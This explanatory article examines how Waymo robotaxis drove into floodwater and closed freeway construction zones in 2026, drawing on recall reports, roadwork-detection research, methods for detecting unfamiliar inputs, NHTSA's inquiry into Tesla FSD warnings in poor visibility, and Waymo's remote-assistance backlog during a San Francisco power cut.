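Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, yet in 2026 some of them drove into floodwater and closed freeway lanes. In the best-documented flood incident, the car detected the water and then drove into it. The main evidence comes from recall reports. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must send NHTSA a report describing the defect, the events that led to the recall and the planned remedy. The remedy for a software defect is usually an update, so the cars don't need to go to a workshop.

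### Floodwater, April to November 2026

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* places the road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026), but nobody was hurt.

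Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo said that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The recall covered all 3,791 of its vehicles that could drive without a human, and Waymo reported that all of them had the defect. Every car that runs the same software has the same defect, whereas a faulty batch of brake parts might affect a few cars in a hundred.

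Waymo had already applied an interim remedy on the day of the incident. It used weather-based controls and map changes to narrow the cars' operational design domain (ODD), excluding conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. These limits were meant to keep cars away from floods, and Waymo did not report any change to how a car responds to floodwater when it meets it.

On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that its report lacked a remedy and that it had to file an amended report. By late November, Waymo did not appear to have publicly filed a final remedy. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) refers to a software update that addressed the problem, but the recall documents mention only the operating limits and the new maps.

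Later in May, after several inches of rain in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped in water almost up to its headlights, according to footage described in Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). The interim limits had been in force for about a month. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and several Texan cities. SFist (2026) listed four cities in total, CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* listed five, and Semafor counted six. SFist published its list first, so Waymo may have suspended service in more cities afterwards.

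On 18 November, 2.31 inches of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, close to the city's average of 2.6 inches for the whole month. It was the wettest 18 November there since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars in service, but some were still out when the streets flooded. One blocked traffic at a flooded junction beside the Panhandle park, and another sat disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. Mayor Daniel Lurie counted at least five stuck cars. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day.

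One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and Infobae reports that the company's staff took half an hour to get it into the right-hand lane remotely. Waymo told Congress that its remote workers never steer, so they may have suggested a path to the software.

It is unclear why the San Francisco cars stopped. Their software may have detected the water and stopped them, or the water may have disabled them. Stopping in shallow water puts a passenger in less danger than driving into a deep flood, but a stopped car can still block an ambulance. A careful driver would have taken another route before reaching the water, and a self-driving car can do this only if it recognises the flood while another route is still available.

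Waymo suspended Bay Area service again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending service avoids the danger but doesn't solve the problem of driving in heavy rain.

### Closed ramps and lanes

Waymo's cars began using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The table lists the incidents that led to a recall in June 2026 and to California's freeway ban in November.

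| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | One entry into a planned construction zone, past signs that closed the ramp |
| 19 April | Phoenix | Five more entries of the same kind |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 5 November | US 101 near Burlingame, California | Three cars entered an active construction zone |
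| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | One car tried to pass police who were slowing the traffic |

Waymo gave the account of April and May in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). After the Phoenix entries, the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. The seven Bay Area entries came less than a month later, and Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways.

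In May, Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo from San Mateo to San Francisco. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he describes lanes merging ahead and the car starting to "freak out". It then sped through the construction zone with police in pursuit, and later left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. According to SFist, a video Slade posted shows that a remote operator had taken over the car before any of this began. If so, a human instruction may have contributed to the incident. Waymo's recall report does not mention remote staff in its account of the May entries into construction zones.

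The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all of them cars with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human. In its first report to NHTSA, on 17 June, Waymo promised better software without giving many details. An amended report of 2 July describes the new software, which was meant to:

- recognise freeway construction zones more reliably
- give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards
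- slow the car down when it may be inside one
- respond better to emergency vehicles there.

Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance and to give remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. All its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

Waymo probably drove on freeways without public passengers for about a month before public rides returned there. In its amended report, it said that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June. Public rides resumed on 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. Holt (2026), in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*, reported the return on the same day, and SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) expected the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days. Driving without the public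 first would be a sensible way to check an update, but Waymo did not say who was on board during that month.

Just over three months after public rides resumed, three cars entered the closure on US 101. The Associated Press (2026) dates this to 5 November and the encounter with the California Highway Patrol to the next day. The police were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them, usually to clear the road ahead. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

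The California DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November and announced the restriction on 17 November. It called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people and machines were working. Waymo says the encounters on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. The restriction also covers driverless testing, so Waymo's freeway tests in the state now need a specialist behind the wheel. CBS News reports that to have the restriction lifted, the company must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

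Soon after the announcement, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. Waymo had already released an update for that problem after a collision involving an officer directing traffic. The new recall for closed lanes suggests that the June software had not fully solved the problem, though the November entries may have had a different cause.

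### Thirteen events and 10,000 construction zones a day

When Waymo suspended its freeway service in May, it said that its cars safely navigated construction zones "more than 10,000 times each day". Its recall report lists 13 entries into closed ramps or lanes. The two figures may not be comparable. At 10,000 zones a day, the cars would have met about 380,000 zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, which would make one failure for every 29,000 zones.

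But Waymo's 10,000 covers construction zones in general, many of which may be a few cones beside a city street, while the 13 failures all happened at closed freeway ramps or lanes. If only one encounter in 1,000 involved such a closure, the cars encountered 380 closures and failed at 3.4% of them. Waymo did not say how many closed freeway ramps and lanes its cars handled correctly, so nobody outside the company can tell how often they failed at these closures.

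The number of failures is also uncertain. Waymo wrote that it restricted freeway driving after considering "these and other events", so there may have been more than 13. It also did not explain what it counts as navigating a zone safely.

The failures were also not independent. Five happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the seven Bay Area entries may amount to one failure repeated seven times. Treating all 13 failures as separate therefore makes the failure rate look more precise than it is. The repetition is also a safety problem, because a fleet may keep sending cars into the same closed lane until somebody stops it, whereas if one human driver misreads a closure, the next will often get it right.

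Even without a failure rate, this cluster of roadworks incidents is good evidence of brittleness, because most drivers stay out of a coned-off freeway lane. The evidence from the floods is weaker, because there are fewer documented cases and human drivers also misjudge the depth of water. Still, the car in San Antonio had detected the danger, and a competent driver who suspected a road was impassable would have stopped.

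### Detecting a danger and responding to it

Waymo's reports describe three different faults. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs marking the ramps as closed. In San Antonio, the car detected the water but responded incorrectly. In the Bay Area, according to the NHTSA report, the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. It is therefore unclear how many of the seven cars recognised the zone and drove in anyway.

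These faults need different remedies. More labelled pictures of ramp-closure signs might have helped in Phoenix, but more pictures of floods would have done little in San Antonio if the software could already detect water and either estimated its depth wrongly or estimated it correctly and kept the car going anyway.

A simple model of the decision shows how a car can detect a danger and still drive into it. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, C the cost of entering deep water, and S the cost of stopping on a fast road, where another vehicle might hit the car from behind. Assume that driving through shallow water costs nothing. Stopping is then the better choice when

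p × C > S, or p > S / C

If entering deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping, the car should stop whenever the probability p that the water is deep is above 1%. Suppose the true probability is 5%. The car may still drive on because it estimates p at 0.5%, perhaps because nearly all the water in its training data was shallow. Or it may estimate p correctly but treat deep water as only 10 times as bad as stopping, which raises the threshold to 10%. In both cases, an observer would see the car drive into the water. If the planner can also slow down, it may do that as a compromise. Slowing works well for a puddle but doesn't help much if the water is deep enough to carry the car away.

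The same reasoning applies on a freeway. Suppose a slow lorry is ahead in the open lane and the lane beside it is coned off. If the software treats getting close to the lorry as worse than crossing a line of cones, it may steer between the cones even though it has detected them. A closed lane is usually empty, and on an ordinary freeway an empty lane is a good sign that the car can drive at speed. This could explain why the cars did not slow down after entering the closed lanes, but it is speculation. Waymo hasn't said which hazards its cars were avoiding or how its planner weighs them.

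Waymo has not publicly said why its cars drove into floodwater or closed roadworks. It left the cause field on NHTSA's form blank in the flood report and in both versions of the roadworks report, and described only what the cars did wrong. Blaming a learned component is therefore an inference. It is reasonable for the recognition failures, because Waymo's perception relies on trained models and the remedy included better recognition. But engineers may have set the priority of different hazards by hand. An outdated map, a gap in the validation layer or a bad instruction from remote staff could also have contributed.

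### Why roadworks are hard to interpret

When a ramp is closed, a car's stored map is out of date. It still shows the ramp as open, which counts against the evidence from the few signs and cones that mark the closure. The Phoenix closures were all planned in advance, but the cars evidently did not have that information or did not act on it.

Cones also change what lane lines mean, which is a concept shift for any part of the software that receives the lines without the cones. Cones close a lane only by convention, and the seven Bay Area cars drove between them. In Germany, the upright panels that mark off roadworks typically stand 10 metres apart, or 5 metres in towns, according to *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring, 2026). A car fits easily through a gap of that size, and lidar can measure the gap perfectly and find nothing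 in the way. The software also has to know that the separate objects form a single barrier.

The barriers, signs and vehicles at roadworks also vary with the type of work, its stage and its location. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) write in *ROADWork Dataset* that "no two work zones are truly alike". Their images from 18 American cities include 360 different texts on temporary signs, along with 62 kinds of arrow, symbol or picture. Even police cars look different from one city to the next. The scene can also change while a car waits. In one of their recordings, a worker turns a sign from "STOP" to "SLOW" after a lorry has passed, so the correct response changes while the picture stays almost the same.

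People find roadworks difficult too. Ghosh and colleagues cite 954 deaths in American work zones in 2021, but that figure covers every kind of work-zone crash, so it doesn't show how often human drivers enter a closed lane by mistake.

### Results from the ROADWork dataset

Older public driving datasets contain few roadworks. One of the best known, nuScenes, has only 19 drives that include them. Ghosh and colleagues created ROADWork to fill this gap. They collected 7,416 images and had people mark 15 types of object, such as cones, barriers, workers and arrow boards. They compared general-purpose models with models trained on the new images.

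| Task | General-purpose model | Model trained on ROADWork |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting roadwork objects (average precision, 0 to 100) | 4.2 | 30.4 |
| Detecting and classifying temporary signs (average precision) | 1.1 | 25.0 |
| Images of roadworks found in BDD100K, another driving dataset | 32 | 411 |
| Precision of that search | 52% | 85% |
| Describing the scene (SPICE, 0 to 100) | 9.9 | 42.7 |

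SPICE measures how well the objects and relations in a description match those in a human's description. The search's precision is the share of flagged images that showed roadworks.

The general-purpose detectors had learned from huge collections of images and captions, but these evidently included little about roadworks. Training on a few thousand relevant pictures raised their scores a great deal, but the scores were still low, especially for signs. The model that described scenes also kept mentioning objects that weren't there, though less often when the researchers gave it the output of their roadworks detector.

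Distance made signs much harder to read. An existing text-reading program got 56% of the words on temporary signs right, but only 13% on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels in the image. Enlarging the image around each sign raised the 13% to about 35%. Small signs are mostly distant ones, and a car on a freeway has to read signs from far away to have room to stop. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), a car that reacts in one second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 113 metres.

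Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained in one city would work in others. They adapted it to the new cities using unlabelled pictures, and compared it with a detector trained on labelled pictures from every city. The adapted detector scored 5.4 points lower on cones, 12.6 lower on drums and 20.7 lower on vertical panels. Panels vary more from city to city than cones, which look much the same everywhere. The gap matters for a company that expands quickly, because collecting labelled pictures of roadworks in each new city takes time.

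Finally, the researchers trained a model to predict where a car would go next, using the paths of real drivers through roadworks. For 53.6% of the images, the predicted destination was within half a degree of the real one, or about 44 cm to either side at a distance of 50 metres. For whole paths, the figure was 75.3%. Some of the remaining predictions may have been safe, because there is often more than one acceptable way through. But this was an open-loop test, so the model's mistakes did not affect the situations it was tested on next.

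Nearly all the pictures in ROADWork show dry weather and daylight, so it cannot show how well a model handles roadworks in the dark or in the rain. ROADWork also did not test any robotaxi company's software. Waymo has far more data and several more sensors, and the vision models in the comparison are now old. The results show why a model without relevant examples does badly at roadworks, but they are little help in estimating how often a Waymo does.

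### Later research on roadworks

Wullrich and colleagues had to adapt ROADWork for use in Berlin. They discarded most of its 15 object types because these did not mark the edge of the works or did not match German standards. Traffic cones made up 68% of the labelled objects in the American pictures they kept, but only 89 of more than 10,500 objects in their own Berlin recordings, because German crews rarely use cones for planned roadworks. A detector that had learned to recognise roadworks mainly by cones would therefore miss most German sites. The researchers trained their detector on the American pictures first and then on the German ones.

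They also had to choose between missed objects and false alarms. With a very low threshold for reporting an object, the detector found about 90% of them, but up to 6% of its reports for some types were false, and a false report could make a car brake for no reason. When they raised the threshold until false alarms almost disappeared, the detector found only about 75% of barriers and of one type of panel. Most of the objects it missed were far away, so it would find them as the car came closer, a delay that is acceptable on a city street but more dangerous on a freeway.

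Driving faster also gives a self-driving system less time to confirm what it detects. The Berlin system requires five detections at 50 km/h before it counts an object as part of a construction site, but only two at 100 km/h, because the car passes the object sooner. It tracks objects up to 50 metres away, a distance a car at 65 mph covers in less than two seconds. Waymo's sensors reach much further, but its cars still have less time at higher speeds.

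A simple change to the training data reduced both kinds of error. At first, 10% of the training pictures showed no roadworks. The researchers went through about 20 hours of test drives, collected more than 3,200 frames that had caused problems and added them as examples of ordinary streets, which raised the share to 60%. False alarms fell by more than 80% and missed objects by 25%, apparently because the new pictures helped the detector distinguish barriers from things that resemble them.

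Other researchers have moved from detecting roadworks to planning a path through them. According to *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025), most earlier studies dealt only with perception. *WorkDrive* (2026) criticises a previous planning method for matching each scene to known patterns of failure and correcting the output with rules. That method is unlikely to help with a layout that nobody has recorded. *WorkDrive* instead trains a vision-language model on written explanations that connect what is visible to what the car should do. It also rewards the model when its path matches the action it has stated. Both steps improved the predicted paths.

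*WZPlanner* (2026) adds a closed-loop test, in which a model drives 228 routes through 76 simulated construction zones in three kinds of weather. This is closer to what a robotaxi does than predicting a path from a picture. But about 97% of the 154,656 examples in the accompanying dataset are synthetic. Simulated cones stand where a programmer put them, whereas real crews leave gaps, knock cones over and improvise.

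### What shared roadworks data can supply

If the road authority told a car about a closure, the car would not have to work everything out from cones and signs. *SAGE* (2026), a study of how to predict a car's path through roadworks, cites the Work Zone Data Exchange, a common American format for publishing details of roadworks, such as where and when they take place and which lanes they close. An operator could use such data to route its cars around a closed ramp before any of them came near it.

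Even imprecise data can change how a car should interpret what it sees. Wullrich and colleagues describe earlier research that estimated the probability of roadworks along a route by combining uncertain information from the web with the cones and signs the car detected. Suppose a car detects a few cones in a pattern that is 20 times as likely if the lane is closed as if it is open. If one lane in 1,000 is closed at any time, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a closure is only about 2%. If the road authority has announced a closure there, and 80% of announced closures take place on time, the probability is about 99%.

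The same calculation shows the danger of trusting such data too much. Crews start late, move to another lane or close a road in an emergency without announcing it. If the software assumes that only one in 100,000 lanes without an announced closure is closed, the same cones raise the probability of a closure to just 0.02%, and the car drives on. The operator therefore has to treat a missing announcement as weak evidence that the lane is open.

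Cars can also supply the data. The Berlin system located the edges of construction sites to within half a metre, and Wullrich and colleagues suggest that authorities could use such measurements to keep their records and maps up to date. In a robotaxi fleet, the first car to detect a closure could warn the rest. If the first car to arrive failed to recognise the closure, the next would get no warning unless the operator noticed the mistake before it arrived.

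Shared data would probably have been most useful in Phoenix, where the closures were planned, and Waymo's remedy did include better identification of planned zones. Its value in the Bay Area is less clear, because Waymo did not say whether the work there had been announced. For emergencies, new California rules close an area to driverless cars during a public safety incident and require any cars already inside to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. But a traffic break starts when a patrol car begins to slow traffic, and a car 50 metres behind it has to recognise what the officer is doing without any announcement.

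## Can a system recognise unfamiliar conditions and respond safely?

A car that can't interpret a scene can still avoid harm if it detects the problem in time and then slows down, stops or gets help. Events on public roads suggest that both detection and response can fail. Since 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's supervised system detects when its cameras can't see well enough. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led so many Waymo cars to request remote assistance that the staff couldn't keep up.

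### Four ways to detect an unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The cheapest detector uses the model's own confidence. A classifier first calculates a number z, called a logit, for each of the K classes it knows. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

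pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose a model has classes only for cars, lorries and pedestrians, and gives an object logits of 10, 4 and 2. Its maximum softmax probability is 99.7%, so the detector does not flag the object as unfamiliar.

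Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 7, 1 and −1 also give 99.7%, although each is three lower, which may mean that the model found less evidence for every class. The energy score keeps this information:

E = −log[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

The energy is −10.0 for the first object and −7.0 for the second. Higher energy suggests a less familiar input, so a threshold of −8 would flag only the second object.

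Other detectors look at an earlier stage of the network, where it has turned the image into a list of numbers called features. Engineers record the average μ and standard deviation σ of each feature over the training data, and then measure how far the features h of a new image lie from those averages:

D = √[((h₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((h₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …]

This is the Mahalanobis distance for uncorrelated features. The general version also accounts for correlations between features, and many detectors use the distance to the nearest class instead of the overall average. Suppose edge sharpness has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and brightness has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A foggy image with a sharpness of 30 and a brightness of 120 is 4 standard deviations from the average sharpness and 1 from the average brightness, so its distance is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1.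 If both features follow a bell curve, only about 1 training image in 5,000 lies that far out.

Engineers can also train an ensemble, meaning several copies of a model that differ in their random seeds, and check whether the copies agree. If copy m gives a probability pₘ that a lane is closed, and p̄ is the average over all M copies, their disagreement is

V = (1/M) × [(p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²]

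If four copies all give 50%, their outputs indicate an ambiguous scene, but V is zero because the outputs don't differ. If two give 99% and two give 1%, the average is still 50%, but V is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. The training data evidently did not determine what to do in such a scene. The drawback is that every extra copy needs computing power. Tao and colleagues see methods that run a network several times as unattractive for self-driving cars, which have to respond quickly.

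### Why a model can be confident and wrong

A softmax classifier has no output for "none of these". If a sofa is lying in the road, a model whose only classes are car, lorry and pedestrian will assign those three classes probabilities that add up to 100%.

A model can be highly confident about an input unlike its training data, because confidence depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between two answers. Suppose a linear model gives an object a log-odds of 2 for being a car, which is a probability of 88%. An object five times as far from the boundary gets a log-odds of 10, or 99.995%, even if no training example was close to it. Many deep networks also behave linearly far from their training data, so their confidence can approach 100% on inputs unlike any in that data.

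Spurious cues make this worse. The earlier model that relied on arrow boards gave a lane closed by cones alone a total of −8. Read as log-odds, that is a 99.97% probability that the lane is open, so a detector based on confidence would raise no alarm. The general version of the Mahalanobis distance could catch this case, because cones never appeared without a board in training. But it can only measure differences that the features preserve. If a network has learned to ignore small cones, or represents deep water the same way as a wet road, the distance will be small. An ensemble can fail similarly, because copies that share a spurious cue can agree on the wrong answer.

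These detectors all miss a concept shift if the input stays the same. For example, a red light in New York looks the same as one in the city where a model was trained, even if the correct response to it is different.

### Training a model to report damage

Tao and colleagues give their driving model, VG-SAF, an explicit way to signal trouble. A common approach is to have a network predict how large its own errors will be. If e is the error and b is the spread that the network predicts, the loss for a Laplace distribution is

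|e| / b + log(2b)

This is lowest when b equals |e|, so the network does best by predicting a large spread where errors are likely to be large. The researchers consider this approach unstable for badly damaged images, which may no longer contain enough evidence to learn from. They therefore added eight kinds of camera fault and five kinds of lidar fault to the training data and recorded the severity of the damage at each pixel. Then they trained the model's reliability estimates to follow that severity.

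The model also produces a single figure for the uncertainty of its planned path, which another program could use to slow the car. According to Tao and colleagues, this figure rises when damage is severe or affects both sensors, even when the damage is worse than any in training. However, a worse case of a familiar fault is probably easier to recognise than a fault nobody simulated. Someone also has to choose how much uncertainty should make the car react.

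### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 99% of unfamiliar frames but also raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones. A million frames then contain 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the detector catches 99. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 frames. The share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

At ten frames a second, the car would get a false alarm about every ten seconds. Braking each time would endanger the traffic behind. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 frame in 10,000. Engineers can lower the rate by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar frames.

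Combining frames over time can help a great deal. If the car reacted only after three alarms in a row, and errors in successive frames were independent, it would react to one familiar sequence in a million and still catch 97% of unfamiliar ones. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a strange shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. The table shows how much the results depend on whether errors are independent, assuming that unfamiliar sequences are also 1 in 10,000.

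| Rule for reacting | False alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 1% |
| Three in a row, independent errors | 0.0001% | 99% |
| Three in a row, each false alarm 90% likely to repeat | 0.8% | 1.2% |

When errors are strongly correlated, waiting for three frames barely helps. Waiting longer filters out shadows that the car soon passes, but at 65 mph a car travels 26 metres between the first frame and the tenth.

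Unfamiliar frames also come in consecutive runs. If a car records a million frames in 28 hours of driving, the 100 unfamiliar ones might all come from ten seconds in a dust cloud. A detector that catches 99% of unfamiliar frames could miss every frame of one cloud in a hundred. Engineers therefore need to count the clouds it misses and measure how soon it detects the others.

Evidence from outside the image can help more, as with announced roadworks. If a weather service reports fog nearby and 1 frame in 100 is therefore likely to be unfamiliar, half of the original detector's alarms are real.

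### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on the driver to recognise when visibility is too poor for the cameras and take over. In October 2024, NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

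On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes this as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The inquiry now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

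The engineering analysis focuses on what Tesla calls its degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla developed the system when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

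A warning just before a crash is of little use. Suppose a driver is travelling at 65 mph, needs two seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs about 142 metres to stop. If the warning comes one second before impact, the car is 29 metres away and hits the obstacle before the driver touches the brake.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and it suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six. When NHTSA upgraded its inquiry, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

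NHTSA notes that Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Better use of the camera's raw data could recover details that ordinary image processing discards, but not details lost because the light exceeded what a pixel can register, and it would not remove fog or dust.

The nine crashes are reasonable evidence that the warnings can fail, but they are little help in estimating how often, because a warning that worked usually leaves no public record. The total of 3.2 million vehicles is a poor basis for a failure rate, since some owners may never have used FSD in fog. The crash count may also be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

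### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks Tesla for much of the missing information in 24 requests. The agency wants the alarm threshold for two versions of the detector, and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for each. It also asks how many of the training examples contained fog, glare or dust, and how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then alert the driver.

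NHTSA also asks Tesla which updates since April 2023 were meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real problems. Raising a threshold to stop needless braking could help explain the late warnings, but no public evidence shows that Tesla did so.

The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent yellow alert makes false alarms less annoying and may make drivers less tempted to ignore every alarm. But it is easier to miss when the danger is real, especially for a driver who isn't looking at the screen.

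Drivers' beliefs about the system affect how they respond. NHTSA asks Tesla to justify 15 public statements, including a company post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that the system requires active supervision. The agency suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that poor visibility had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

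Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about individual crashes, false braking and an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The August deadline did not change for the requests about the detector's thresholds and error counts.

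The public may never see Tesla's answers. Tesla claimed confidentiality for an entire earlier response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), so the agency published none of it. After NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction.

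The inquiry was still open in the autumn of 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The article describes a crash on 13 October in which a Tesla entered a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was on, and nothing suggests that fog or glare was involved. If his account is right, even an early warning would have had to wake him before he could respond.

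In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a limited group of owners. In the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims better speed control in bad weather and says the system monitors drivers less strictly in its faster driving modes. The looser monitoring could leave some drivers less ready to respond to a warning.

### What should a driverless car do?

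A driverless car can't hand control to someone in the driver's seat, so when it can't continue safely, it has to bring itself to a stable stop that keeps the risk of a crash low. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition. A parking space is usually a safe place to stop, but a freeway lane, a level crossing or the exit of a fire station is not.

The car has more options if it recognises the problem early. While its cameras can still see the road, it can slow down and look for a side street. Once they can't, it may only have information about its surroundings from a few seconds ago, and stopping in its lane may be the least bad choice. As with the cars stuck at floodwater, stopping can protect the passengers but still block an ambulance.

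Remote assistance can also help when the software can't classify a scene, because a person may still understand it. But that person needs a working connection and enough time to look, and the system works only if few cars need help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected as many as 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

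Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. The company says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm its choice before it goes. The power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

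Asking for confirmation that a traffic signal is dark makes sense on an ordinary day. Suppose 1 signal in 10,000 is dark, and the software mistakes 1 lit signal in 1,000 for a dark one, perhaps because of glare. A signal that looks dark then has only about a 9% chance of being dark. The other 91% of the time, the signal is lit and might be red for the car and green for the cross traffic. If 90% of the signals in a district have lost power, the probability rises to 99.99%, and confirmation adds almost nothing. Waymo has not said what triggers its cars' requests, but a car without information about the power cut could keep requesting checks it no longer needs.

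A simple calculation shows how quickly the delays can grow. Take the 70 or so agents that Waymo had on duty in February 2026, and suppose they all help cars in one city and spend a minute on each request. Suppose also that each car drives for six minutes between requests. If N cars are on the road and there is a queue, the average time W from request to answer satisfies

N / (6 + W) = 70, or W = N/70 − 6

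With 300 cars, the agents can keep up, and each car waits about a minute. With 600 cars the wait is 2.6 minutes, and with 1,200 it is 11 minutes, more than four times as long. All these figures except the number of agents are invented, and a real queue would also depend on how long each stopped car held up the others.

The failure of mobile networks may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular service as well as traffic signals, and warns that an earthquake or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen in the street. Waymo's explanation focuses on the backlog. Extra staff can shorten the backlog but can't help a car they can't reach, so a car without a connection has to be able to cross the junction or park by itself.

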